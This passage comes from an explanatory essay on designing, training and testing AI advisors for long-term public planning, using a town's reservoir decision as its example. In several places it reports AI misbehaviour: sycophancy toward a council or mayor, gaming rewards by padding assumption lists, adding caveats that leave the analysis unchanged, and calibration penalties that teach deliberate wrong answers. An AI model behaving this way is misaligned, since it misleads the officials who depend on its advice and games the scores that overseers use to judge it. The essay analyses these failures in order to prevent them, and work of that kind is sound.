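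It makes sense for the advisor to state each assumption with the point at which it fails, then ask what the council will do if that happens. The council needs a plan to answer "What will the town do if one farmer refuses to sell?", but could simply say yes to "Do you agree that the farmers will sell?"

### Devil's advocates in the council chamber

Members of a council often know different things and don't always share them in discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help. They split 414 people into 138 groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew four facts about every candidate that the whole group knew, and two that no one else in the group did. A group could identify the best candidate only if its members shared the facts that they alone knew.

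In two-thirds of the groups, a language model followed the chat. After each member's message, it rated how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for a neglected candidate. It took the highest-rated action if the rating was above 70 out of 100. The model had no facts about the candidates beyond what people wrote.

Fifteen of 46 groups (33 percent) agreed unanimously on the right candidate without the model, compared with 26 of 46 (57 percent) with it, whether it messaged the whole group publicly or each member privately. Groups that received public messages shared an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without the model. Participants also preferred the public messages.

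Córdova and colleagues tested all three kinds of message together, so the gain can't be credited to the devil's advocate alone. Some of it may also reflect a greater tendency to agree. A group succeeded only if all its members chose the right candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate were more than four times as high with the model. Unanimity is less valuable to a town whose hydrologists have good reasons to disagree. Members also shared more of what they knew, which is more relevant here because a council needs to hear about the farmers' land or the upstream town before it votes.

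Power imbalances make this harder. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. The researchers gave the seniors and the junior different information so that they would disagree. In some discussions, a language model regularly questioned the majority's view. In others, the junior could also privately send objections to the model, which rephrased them and posted them as its own.

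The model's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and the juniors' satisfaction. When the model passed on the juniors' objections, the juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Overall, about 80 percent of the decisions still matched what the seniors wanted. In an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), the AI's dissent made one junior feel less alone, while another saw little point in the extra effort if the outcome stayed the same.

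An AI advisor should therefore argue openly against one load-bearing assumption at a time, and say that the argument is its own. It shouldn't disguise an official's objection as machine output. Before an official raises something privately, the advisor should explain who will see it.

### A one-page report for the town

If the council values each missing unit of water at $1 million, the reservoir is cheaper on average than desalination under all three hydrologists' estimates, so the advisor recommends it.

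It is less clear whether to hedge against a drier river. Buying the coastal site and permits for $20 million breaks even at a 44 percent chance of needing the desalination plant. The hydrologists estimate the chance that the reservoir will be too small at 6, 22 and 47 percent, so the purchase pays off only under the highest estimate. The advisor instead suggests finding out what an option to buy the site would cost.

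Before the meeting, each council member privately writes down a preferred plan, or "I can't tell yet", and what would change their mind. They then receive this page:

> Recommendation: enlarge the reservoir. If demand grows by 10 percent, it will supply enough water in 2050 unless the river's flow falls by more than about 13 percent. Desalination becomes the cheaper choice under the driest estimate if each missing unit costs the town more than about $2.5 million.
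>
> The plan depends on these assumptions, in the order in which the town may have to act:

| Assumption | If it fails | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmers will sell their land | The town cannot build the reservoir | An owner has not signed by the end of June | Sign no building contract until every owner has signed |
| The present supply will last until 2035 | Shortages begin before the reservoir is ready; a 5 percent fall in flow is enough | The reservoir's level at the end of summer | Agree on terms for a pipe to the neighboring town |
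| The river's flow will fall by no more than 13 percent by 2050 | The town needs a desalination plant, which takes eight years to build | Ten-year average flow, and applications to take water upstream | Get a price for an option on the coastal site |

> The question for the council is what the town will do if one farmer refuses to sell. The advisor could not check what price the farmers would accept, whether the town's water rights cover a larger reservoir, or whether the town upstream plans to take more water. The town engineer will ask the farmers and the upstream town, and the town's lawyer will check the water rights. The chair of the water committee approved leaving two assumptions off this page: that demand will grow by 10 percent, which the regional authority told the town to assume, and that customers will buy enough water at the new price. Both are in the attached full list.

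## Whether these methods improve decisions

Whether the town has enough water in 2050 won't show if listing assumptions was worth the trouble, because the town will carry out one plan in one future and nobody will see how another plan would have done. The town could run short even if its council follows every recommendation in the report, or have enough because of a run of wet years even if the council ignores it.

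### Why good evidence is hard to get

Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works. Following one plan for decades wouldn't prove it either, unless a competing plan ran in parallel.

Outcomes can make a good decision look bad. Suppose the town has a 60 percent chance of needing its desalination plant. Buying the site early is sensible, because the purchase breaks even at 44 percent. But there is a 40 percent chance that the town will never need the plant, in which case voters will conclude that the council wasted $20 million.

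Luck evens out over many plans, but it takes a great many. If a method raised the share of plans that succeed from 70 to 80 percent, researchers who wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need

Plans per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² = 290

In the sample-size calculation, 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 percent. Researchers would have to follow 290 plans made with the method and 290 made without it, in many cases for decades. They would also have to assign the method at random, since organizations that choose a careful method may already have better staff.

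Dewar and colleagues proposed the more modest test of whether planners find a method useful. They judged that assumption-based planning passed, because the Army's doctrine and personnel planners had used it and others were studying it. Interest from outside the Army was too recent to count as evidence.

One reported failure of the method involved the Army Modernization Memorandum, which began as a ranked list of every equipment improvement the Army might want, regardless of cost. The list covered almost anything that could happen, so the assumptions behind it were too general to be worth testing. After officials cut the list to fit a budget, it became a suitable plan for the method.

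Use by planners is weak evidence, though. People may keep using a method because their superiors require it or because it feels rigorous.

### Robust decision making in use

Most of the evidence for robust decision making also comes from cases where it was used. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's amended plan failed in far fewer modeled futures than the original, but the same model guided the changes and scored the result, so the improvement is known only within that model. The warning in the 2012 Colorado River study was accurate, but the remedies that followed were too small.

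It is also unclear how much the later analysis influenced the government's 2026 decision on the river. No one appears to have assigned some agencies to use robust decision making and others to use ordinary planning, then compared the results.

Surveys before and after a workshop are more practical. They can show that participants changed their minds, but not that the change was for the better, and participants may give the answers they think the organizers want. Asking each person to name the conditions in which the plan fails is more informative, because researchers can check the answers against the model. A council member who had understood the reservoir analysis would mention a fall in flow of about 13 percent. A few years later, researchers could check whether the agency had changed a budget, a contract or a trigger as a result.

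### The estimate that made structured techniques compulsory

Intelligence analysts use similar methods, called structured analytic techniques, which researchers have tested more directly. These step-by-step procedures, which include the key assumptions check, are meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and to counter common biases.

US intelligence agencies widely adopted these techniques after misjudging Iraq's weapons programs. In a joint estimate in October 2002, they concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Iraq had hidden such weapons from inspectors before, and the estimate depended on the false assumption that it was still doing so. Analysts took missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

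After that failure and the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed a law in 2004 that required the agencies to use these techniques, then called "alternative analysis". *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* lists the nine standards that a later directive set for analysts' work. One requires analysts to distinguish their information from their assumptions and judgments, and another requires them to consider alternatives.

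Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, report that none of the agencies whose staff they interviewed in 2014 routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. Supporters relied largely on "face validity", meaning that a technique designed to counter a known bias appears to do so.

Artner and colleagues also examined a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest. That breadth is useful in a plan, but the techniques may not have caused it. Some offices used them especially on hard subjects, which may need broader treatment anyway.

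A key assumptions check often isn't visible in the finished paper, so reviewers can't always tell whether anyone did one. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested the check by itself. This is a serious gap for anyone designing an AI advisor, since the check is the technique closest to the advisor's main job.

Two related techniques did poorly in experiments. According to Artner and colleagues, academic studies found that appointing a devil's advocate doesn't necessarily make people reexamine their assumptions, and sometimes makes them more confident in the view they already preferred. Two experiments by Philip Tetlock found that developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Defenders of scenarios reply that intelligence agencies use them to describe several futures rather than to predict one. The same defense applies to planners, as long as they don't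 treat a vivid scenario as a likely one.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Researchers have tested analysis of competing hypotheses more than any other technique. An analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece fits each explanation, from −2 (very poor) to 2 (very good). The analyst then counts only the negative ratings and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

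This rule can favor an explanation that no evidence supports over one with strong support. Suppose the town's river gauge shows a sudden drop, caused by either a new diversion upstream or a faulty gauge. Four pieces of evidence strongly support a diversion and have no bearing on whether the gauge is faulty. A fifth fits a diversion very badly (−2) and a faulty gauge slightly badly (−1). The method therefore favors the faulty gauge.

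*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, received a half-day of training and used the technique. The other half worked however they liked and were trained afterward.

All the analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 of the man's traits (such as the languages he spoke), and how common each trait was in each tribe. The correct answer, calculated from these figures, was the most probable tribe, at 46 percent.

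| What the analysts did | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well the facts distinguished the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Tested their conclusion against changed assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

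The last row leaves out nine untrained analysts whose working Dhami and colleagues could not compare with their conclusions.

The training changed how the analysts worked but made little difference to how often they were right. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. Because the groups were small, the result is compatible with anything from a drop in accuracy of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 29.

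The trained analysts were far more likely to test their conclusions, which is the most encouraging result for planners. But their instructions, unlike the other group's, told them to do so, and the difference may show only that people are more likely to do something when asked. That would still be a good reason to ask analysts to test their conclusions.

Many trained analysts also departed from the technique. Only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each tribe, as the rule requires, and only one scored the evidence consistently throughout. The study therefore partly tests how people use the technique in practice. Dhami and colleagues mention another study in which army intelligence officers resisted using the technique even after training and repeated instructions.

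Simple arithmetic helped more than the training. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent in the trained group and 154 percent in the other. A program can correct this by making the smallest overall change that produces the right total. For example, it would reduce estimates of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent by five points each. This correction reduced the average error by 35 percent, and averaging the corrected figures across all 50 analysts reduced it by 61 percent. Averaging also improved random numbers, so part of that gain came from smoothing out extremes rather than from pooling knowledge.

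Earlier experiments had mixed results:

- One from 2000 tested structured hypothesis testing on military analysts at two sets of trials. Accuracy improved markedly in one and hardly changed in the other.
- Another, with 24 participants, found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, but only among people without intelligence experience. The experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with.
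- In a study of nine groups of three students, every group used the technique and every group still showed the bias. It was strongest in groups whose members started with similar beliefs.

A modified version of the technique prompts users for their conclusions, the premises behind them and critical questions about the argument. In a trial with 20 students, those who used it stated their assumptions more explicitly than those who used the standard technique. Dhami and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether this would make anyone's judgment more accurate.

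### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a group imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Collins's *The premortem* describes the usual procedure, which comes from psychologist Gary Klein. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

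Klein supported the technique with a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. In it, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein reported this as a 30 percent gain in the ability to identify reasons correctly, but Collins notes that the experimenters never assessed the quality of the reasons.

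Later experiments often measured confidence. In 2010 Veinott and colleagues had 178 students evaluate a lockdown plan for a swine flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons did. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested 53 students and likewise found that a premortem reduced confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task did.

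Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and neither experiment could show that the plans would have failed. Confidence can also return too easily. In the 2010 experiment, it rose most in the premortem group after the students proposed solutions, whether or not those solutions would have worked.

Gallop and Bischoff's 2016 experiment, which Collins also summarizes, is stronger because its judges scored the ideas themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The judges, a panel of senior faculty, did not know which technique each team had used.

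The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also check for serious risks that the original planners had missed, and the premortem teams found more of those. This is about as close as an experiment has come to testing whether people can find the assumptions that will fail.

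There is also some evidence that premortems improve performance. Fifty-two Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using a premortem in half the exercises and the standard military method of checking a plan in the rest. When teams used a premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer.

The results are less encouraging for people working alone on personal goals. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball or football results, set health goals or solved word puzzles. The premortem made people less confident, but it also made them more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely than other participants to do anything that might improve their results.

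### Weak techniques or unsuitable tests

Skeptics can take these results as evidence that structured techniques have weak effects. Training in competing hypotheses made analysts do more work without noticeably improving their accuracy, and premortems often changed people's confidence but not their actions.

Defenders can reply that the experiments test short puzzles. Artner and colleagues distinguish puzzles, which have a definite answer that evidence can reveal, from mysteries, which depend on events that haven't happened yet. Which tribe the captured man belongs to is a puzzle, while the river's flow in 2050 and whether the farmers will sell their land are mysteries.

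Dhami and colleagues anticipated this objection. Real intelligence problems are harder because evidence may be missing, ambiguous or deliberately misleading. They saw no reason to expect a technique that fails when all the evidence is neatly laid out to succeed on these harder problems.

This answer is persuasive for analysis of competing hypotheses, because the technique discards supporting evidence and gives no guidance on using background rates, such as the tribes' shares of the population. More realistic tests might show other benefits, but these flaws would matter in any setting.

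The evidence on finding assumptions is much weaker. The tribe task supplied every hypothesis and every relevant fact, so a search had nothing hidden to find. A search that was useless in that task could still be valuable to a town whose plan never mentions the farmers' land. The torpedo experiment is closer to the town's situation, and a structured technique did help in it. But it is one experiment, and the case for searching for assumptions still rests mostly on argument.

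Dewar and colleagues proposed judging assumption-based planning by whether planners use it. The analysis of competing hypotheses meets that standard, having spread through intelligence agencies' training courses and official handbooks, even though its scoring rule is faulty. Assumption-based planning doesn't share that flaw, but its popularity with planners can't show that it leads to better plans.

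### What carries over to an AI advisor

Some of the failures came from people applying a technique inconsistently. Among the analysts in both groups whom Dhami and colleagues could assess, the right tribe was chosen by four of the five who scored the evidence consistently and nine of the 29 who scored it inconsistently. These numbers are very small. An AI advisor can remove this source of error by running its scoring in code, and it can also check that probabilities add up to 100 percent.

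Applying a rule consistently doesn't help if the rule is wrong, because the program will repeat the same mistake. An advisor asked to compare explanations for a falling river should start from how common each cause is, then count the evidence for and against each one. It shouldn't adopt a technique just because an official handbook recommends it.

Other results depend on what the participants themselves think and say. An advisor can quickly list reasons for a plan's failure, but nobody has shown that reading them makes officials less overconfident, as coming up with their own reasons seems to. An advisor also can't supply what people in the room know but haven't said. In one of Klein's examples, a team was designing software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had been silent until then said the software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.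 The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

People may not need to do the whole premortem together. In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and those who did it in groups. The sample was too small to rule out a difference, and confidence doesn't show whether people found the right risks. Still, it makes sense to have people write their reasons separately before discussing them, as Klein's procedure requires.

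For the town, the advisor could ask each council member to imagine that it is 2050, the reservoir has failed and the taps run dry every August, and then to explain why. It collects their reasons before showing its own. If a member writes "a dry decade", the advisor asks what the council did or failed to do that made the dry decade so harmful. The answer might be that nobody read the permit applications upstream, or that the council let its option on the coastal site expire. The council can still prevent each of these, so the advisor lists a person responsible and a deadline for each.

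## Training and testing an AI advisor

Developers improve language models largely through reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This has worked very well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to AI advisors, because nobody can quickly check advice about a plan that runs to 2050.

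### Why the usual rewards fall short

Suppose a rater compares two replies about the town's reservoir. One says the reservoir will meet the town's needs until 2050. The other gives the same recommendation but adds that the plan fails if a single farmer refuses to sell. The rater can't check either reply and may prefer the first because it sounds more certain. If the question shows that the council already favors the reservoir, the rater may also prefer whichever reply agrees with the council. A model trained on thousands of such choices can learn to be confident and agreeable, which is one likely source of the sycophancy described earlier. Hydrologists who had read the plan would make better raters, but they are expensive and slow.

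The outcome of a decision is hard to use as a reward for training an AI advisor, because it comes decades after the training has ended and luck makes any single outcome a poor measure of the advice.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Part of their evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but when the original papers' authors graded the agents' papers as if for a conference, they clearly rejected both,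 scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Repeating one test with another company's model revealed nearly all the same faults. Developers have released stronger models since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. Results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, show the same weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

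Advice on a plan is open-ended, but a program can check parts of it, such as whether a quotation appears in the plan or whether the reservoir fails when flow drops by 12.7 percent. Developers can reward those parts directly but need other methods for the rest.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary training rewards a right answer and gives nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know." A model therefore gains by guessing, and loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score:

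Reward = C − (q − C)²

Here C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. If the model states 100 percent confidence, its reward is 1 or −1, an average of 0.2. If it states 60 percent, its reward is 0.84 or −0.36, a higher average of 0.36. Damani and colleagues proved that the average reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right.

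Similar penalties can have the opposite effect. If the penalty were the plain gap between q and C, claiming certainty would still earn 0.2 on average, but saying 60 percent would earn only 0.12. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two recently proposed rewards that do not necessarily encourage good calibration. Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic penalty can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

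Damani and colleagues trained a small model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and sometimes removed the paragraphs it needed. They then tested it on these questions and on six other sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right:

| Training | Right answers, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Right answers, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
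|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and any town's plan will be unfamiliar. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reduced this kind of error further by also having the model report its confidence in its reasoning. When an answer is right, the reward penalizes a gap between the model's confidence in the answer and its confidence in the reasoning. When the answer is wrong, the reward also penalizes confidence in the reasoning. Lee and Lee trained a model on mathematics and tested it on other subjects, where its calibration error was 0.48 after ordinary training, 0.22 with the method of Damani and colleagues, and 0.17 with their own.

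All these questions have known answers. A developer could train an advisor in the same way on forecasts that can be checked soon, such as next summer's water use, though success there would be weak evidence that the advisor can forecast 2050. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a distribution of answers instead of only the most likely one. For a town with three hydrologists, a distribution may be more useful than a better single figure.

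### Rewarding questions and stated assumptions

A question is worth asking if its answer would improve the result. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adds that some questions are valuable mainly because they lead to better ones. For example, knowing who owns the land beside the reservoir doesn't change the plan, but it lets the advisor ask whether the owner has agreed to sell. The training uses simulated users who answer only a limited number of questions, and the assistant doesn't know the limit. Busy officials will also answer only so many questions, so an advisor needs to choose its questions carefully.

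*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses one reward for deciding whether to ask a question and another for how much the question helps draw out the missing fact. A separate model scores the question's helpfulness. That model doesn't change during training, so the standard stays fixed while the assistant learns.

The clearest result comes from *Asking What Matters* (2026), which worked out what kinds of missing information did the most harm across 700 incomplete software requests, and which questions users could answer. A small model trained using these findings did as well as GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions. Software is an easier case because an advisor's developers can run the finished program to see whether an answer helped. For a plan, they would have to measure how much the answer changed a planning model's results, or ask planners whether it made them reconsider.

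Developers can also reward a model for stating what its answer depended on. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) found that showing a model good examples taught it to detect what had influenced its answer, but not to disclose it. Reinforcement learning did teach it to disclose these influences, including on unfamiliar data. The explanations also became shorter, because the model avoided claims that might be inaccurate. This raised precision but risked leaving out context that a human overseer needs. That is the wrong trade-off for an advisor, because recall matters more than precision.

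*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) applies the same idea to what a model assumes about its user. If an advisor has to write down an assumption such as "the council wants to hear that the reservoir is enough", its developers can correct that assumption.

### Debate, critique and written principles

In debate training, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and the winner earns the reward. For example, one model might defend the reservoir while the other attacks it. Debate should help if people can recognize a flaw once someone points it out, even when they would not have found it themselves. But the judge may reward the better speaker, and the debate won't expose an assumption that neither model questions. It is safer to give the attacker one point for each assumption that the planners later accept as load-bearing.

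Critique is simpler, since one model only reviews another's work. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get AI reviews of their papers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents added caveats to their findings but kept the same unpromising approach. A developer who rewards an advisor for "addressing" criticism may therefore get more caveats and the same plan. The reward should depend on whether the advisor reran its analysis or changed its recommendation where the criticism called for it.

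Developers also publish principles for their models' behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both call for honesty about uncertainty and warn against flattering the user. People or models can grade answers against such principles, which provides a training reward when no outcome is available. But the principles alone are too general for planning. An advisor could satisfy "express uncertainty" by remarking that the climate may change. It needs a more specific rule that a grader can check, such as "give the value at which the plan fails and quote the passage that depends on it".

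Later training can also undo good habits. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that models' disclosure of their own failures was unstable under reinforcement learning. These controlled experiments did not measure how often this happens in real use, but they are a good reason to retest an advisor after every update.

### Grading models against intelligence standards

US intelligence agencies have an official scale for rating how well a report meets their standards for analysis. Borek and Marcotte used it to compare Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) reports that the models got their best ratings for considering alternatives, explaining relevance and arguing clearly. They struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty and tell facts from assumptions. A council could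 therefore get a clear, well-argued report that presents the council's guess about the river as a fact.

*Trust but Verify*, a Princeton senior thesis from April 2026, argues that some basic tendencies of language models conflict with the needs of intelligence work, so this work is not just a high-stakes version of ordinary use. The thesis proposes design principles and tries them out in a system that follows posts on X and analyzes world events as they happen. The system's design affected the results, so a council should test its whole advisor, including the instructions and search tools, rather than rely on the underlying model's scores. The system was weak at producing analysis and at handling adversarial content. A tester could check for the second weakness by adding a forged letter from a landowner to the town's files.

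Evidence from social media may not apply to council minutes. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found that the social media intelligence studies it covered concentrated on English-language Twitter, and that none tested language models on any other platform.

Grading against standards is difficult because model outputs and human graders both vary. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit asks how anyone could verify that a model complies, and notes that the same input can produce different outputs. Testers should therefore grade several runs. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies consistent use of the standards as an assumption behind the official directive. Testers can check this assumption by having two people grade each report separately.

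### Four tests of an advisor

No single test covers everything an advisor should do:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with planted assumptions | Whether the advisor finds a known gap | Whether it finds gaps that the testers didn't think of |
| Old plans that are known to have failed | Whether it would have flagged a real failure | Whether it reasoned or remembered, unless testers check |
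| Simulated decisions | Whether its advice leads to better results | Whether the simulation resembles the real world |
| Trials with real planners | Whether people use the advice | Whether the plan succeeds decades later |

A tester can plant an assumption in a complete plan by removing the sentence that shows it holds. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents* similarly deletes parts of fully specified user requests. One version of the town's plan might say that every farmer has signed a contract to sell, and another might leave this out. A good advisor lists the farmers' consent as an assumption only for the second version. If it does so for both, it is probably working from a standard checklist for reservoirs. People should choose what to remove, because a language model would tend to create gaps that other models find easily.

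Old plans provide real failures, but a model's training data may describe them. Any current model has been trained on accounts of what happened after the invasion of Iraq, so it proves little if the model finds the faults in that plan. The cleanest solution is to turn off web search and use plans whose outcomes were published after the model's training ended, or not at all. Kirgis and colleagues chose unpublished papers for this reason.

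Where that isn't possible, the tester can change the names and ask the model, in a separate conversation, what happened to the plan. A model may fail to recognize the plan and still be influenced by what it has read, so it helps to change the facts too. Suppose a real irrigation plan failed because the river dried up. In the altered version, the farms draw on a lake that the river doesn't feed. If the advisor still ranks the river's flow as the most important assumption, it is relying on its memory of the real plan. The test set should also include plans that succeeded, because otherwise an advisor that always predicts disaster will get a perfect score.

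Testers can use a simulation to see the result of the advice. Suppose one farmer refuses to sell in half of the simulated futures, and a council that has already signed a building contract then loses $8 million. Without advice, 30 percent of councils get the farmers' signatures before signing the contract, so the average loss is 0.7 × 0.5 × $8 million = $2.8 million. If 80 percent do so with advice, the average loss falls to $0.8 million. Another group of councils should receive an equally long report with only general warnings, to show whether the specific advice made the difference.

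The simulation should also include pressure. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on data analysis and found that the most accurate models under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push toward a different conclusion. A council that picks its advisor by a general ranking could therefore choose one that gives in to the mayor. Testers can run each case twice, once with a neutral question and once with a mayor who wants the reservoir.

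Trials with real planners come last because they take the most time. Testers could randomly assign towns to plan with or without the advisor, then have judges assess the plans without knowing which towns used it. Judges should also check how much the plans differ from one another, since the CIA (2026) warns that generative AI may drive analysts toward mainstream interpretations. If planners in ten towns with the advisor all worry about the same three things, the advisor may be narrowing what they consider.

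A cheaper trial copies the method of Kirgis and colleagues. The advisor reviews a town's unpublished plan while the staff do their own review, and the staff then grade the advisor's work. Such trials need good records. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), almost every published test of AI on long real-world tasks lacks at least one of four things: a clear definition of what it measures, a record of human help, public logs, or a report of cost alongside performance.

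### Scoring the list

Suppose experts agree that a plan has 8 load-bearing assumptions. The advisor names 20, and 6 of them match:

Recall = 6 / 8 = 75 percent

Precision = 6 / 20 = 30 percent

An advisor scored on recall alone can do better by padding its list. The table compares this list with a shorter one and two padded ones. F1 combines recall and precision, as in Wu's test of AssumptionMiner. The last column gives one point for each match and takes away 0.05 for every other item:

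| Items named | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 63% | 63% | 0.63 | 4.85 |
| 20 | 6 | 75% | 30% | 0.43 | 5.30 |
| 60 | 7 | 88% | 12% | 0.21 | 4.35 |
| 200 | 8 | 100% | 4% | 0.08 | −1.60 |

The list of 200 has the best recall, but at two minutes an item, the pace of the developers who reviewed Wu's lists, it would take nearly seven hours to read. Most planners would give up long before they reached the item about the farmers' land. F1 penalizes extra items too heavily and is highest for the list of 8, which misses three load-bearing assumptions. The points system treats a miss as much worse than a useless item. Its penalty of 0.05 per useless item means that one real find is worth reading 20 useless items, which takes about 40 minutes. An extra item therefore raises the expected score only if it has more than a 1 in 21 chance of matching. Going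 from 20 items to 60 adds only one match in 40 extra items, which lowers the score.

The planners should set the penalty before the test, since a different penalty could change the ranking. Testers should also count each expert assumption only once. Otherwise an advisor could score three times for the same assumption by writing that the farmers will sell, that the land will be available and that no owner will refuse.

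The experts should review the 14 items that didn't match, because they may have missed some load-bearing assumptions. Suppose they find that 2 are load-bearing, 9 are trivial and 3 are beliefs that the plan doesn't depend on. The reference list grows to 10 items, and the advisor has found 8 of them, so recall is 80 percent, precision is 40 percent and the share of trivial items is 45 percent. When testers compare several advisors, the experts should review all the lists mixed together, without knowing which advisor proposed each item. Reviewing only one advisor's extra items would give that advisor an unfair advantage.

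One plan is far too few to measure how often an advisor finds load-bearing assumptions. If it finds 6 out of 8, its true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 97 percent. With 25 plans of 8 assumptions each, the margin of error around 75 percent shrinks to about 6 points, if each find is independent of the others.

Signposts need a different score, the time they leave for a response:

Time to spare = warning before the failure − time the response takes

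If an upstream permit application appears six years before the town runs short of water, a pipe that takes two years to lay would be ready four years early, but a desalination plant that takes eight years to build would be two years late. Testers also have to count false alarms, because an advisor could get excellent lead times by warning every year.

The most important score is how much the advice changes decisions. Because a change can be for the worse, the best test uses pairs of plans, one sound and one flawed, and subtracts the revision rate for sound plans from the rate for flawed ones. If 50 percent of councils revise the flawed plan after reading the advice and 10 percent revise the sound one, the advisor scores 40 points. An advisor that leads half of councils to revise their plans, whether sound or flawed, scores zero.

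### Candor without substance

Any of these rewards can teach an advisor merely to sound candid. If graders give credit for stating assumptions, the easiest way to earn it is to write a paragraph about future rainfall, population growth and political support that fits almost any plan. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did a more convincing version of this, adding caveats that responded to real criticism but left the research as weak as before.

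One way to test for generic caveats is to mix ten from the reservoir plan with ten from a plan for a new hospital, remove the nouns that give away the source, and ask a planner to sort them by plan. If the planner does little better than chance, the caveats contain almost nothing specific to either plan.

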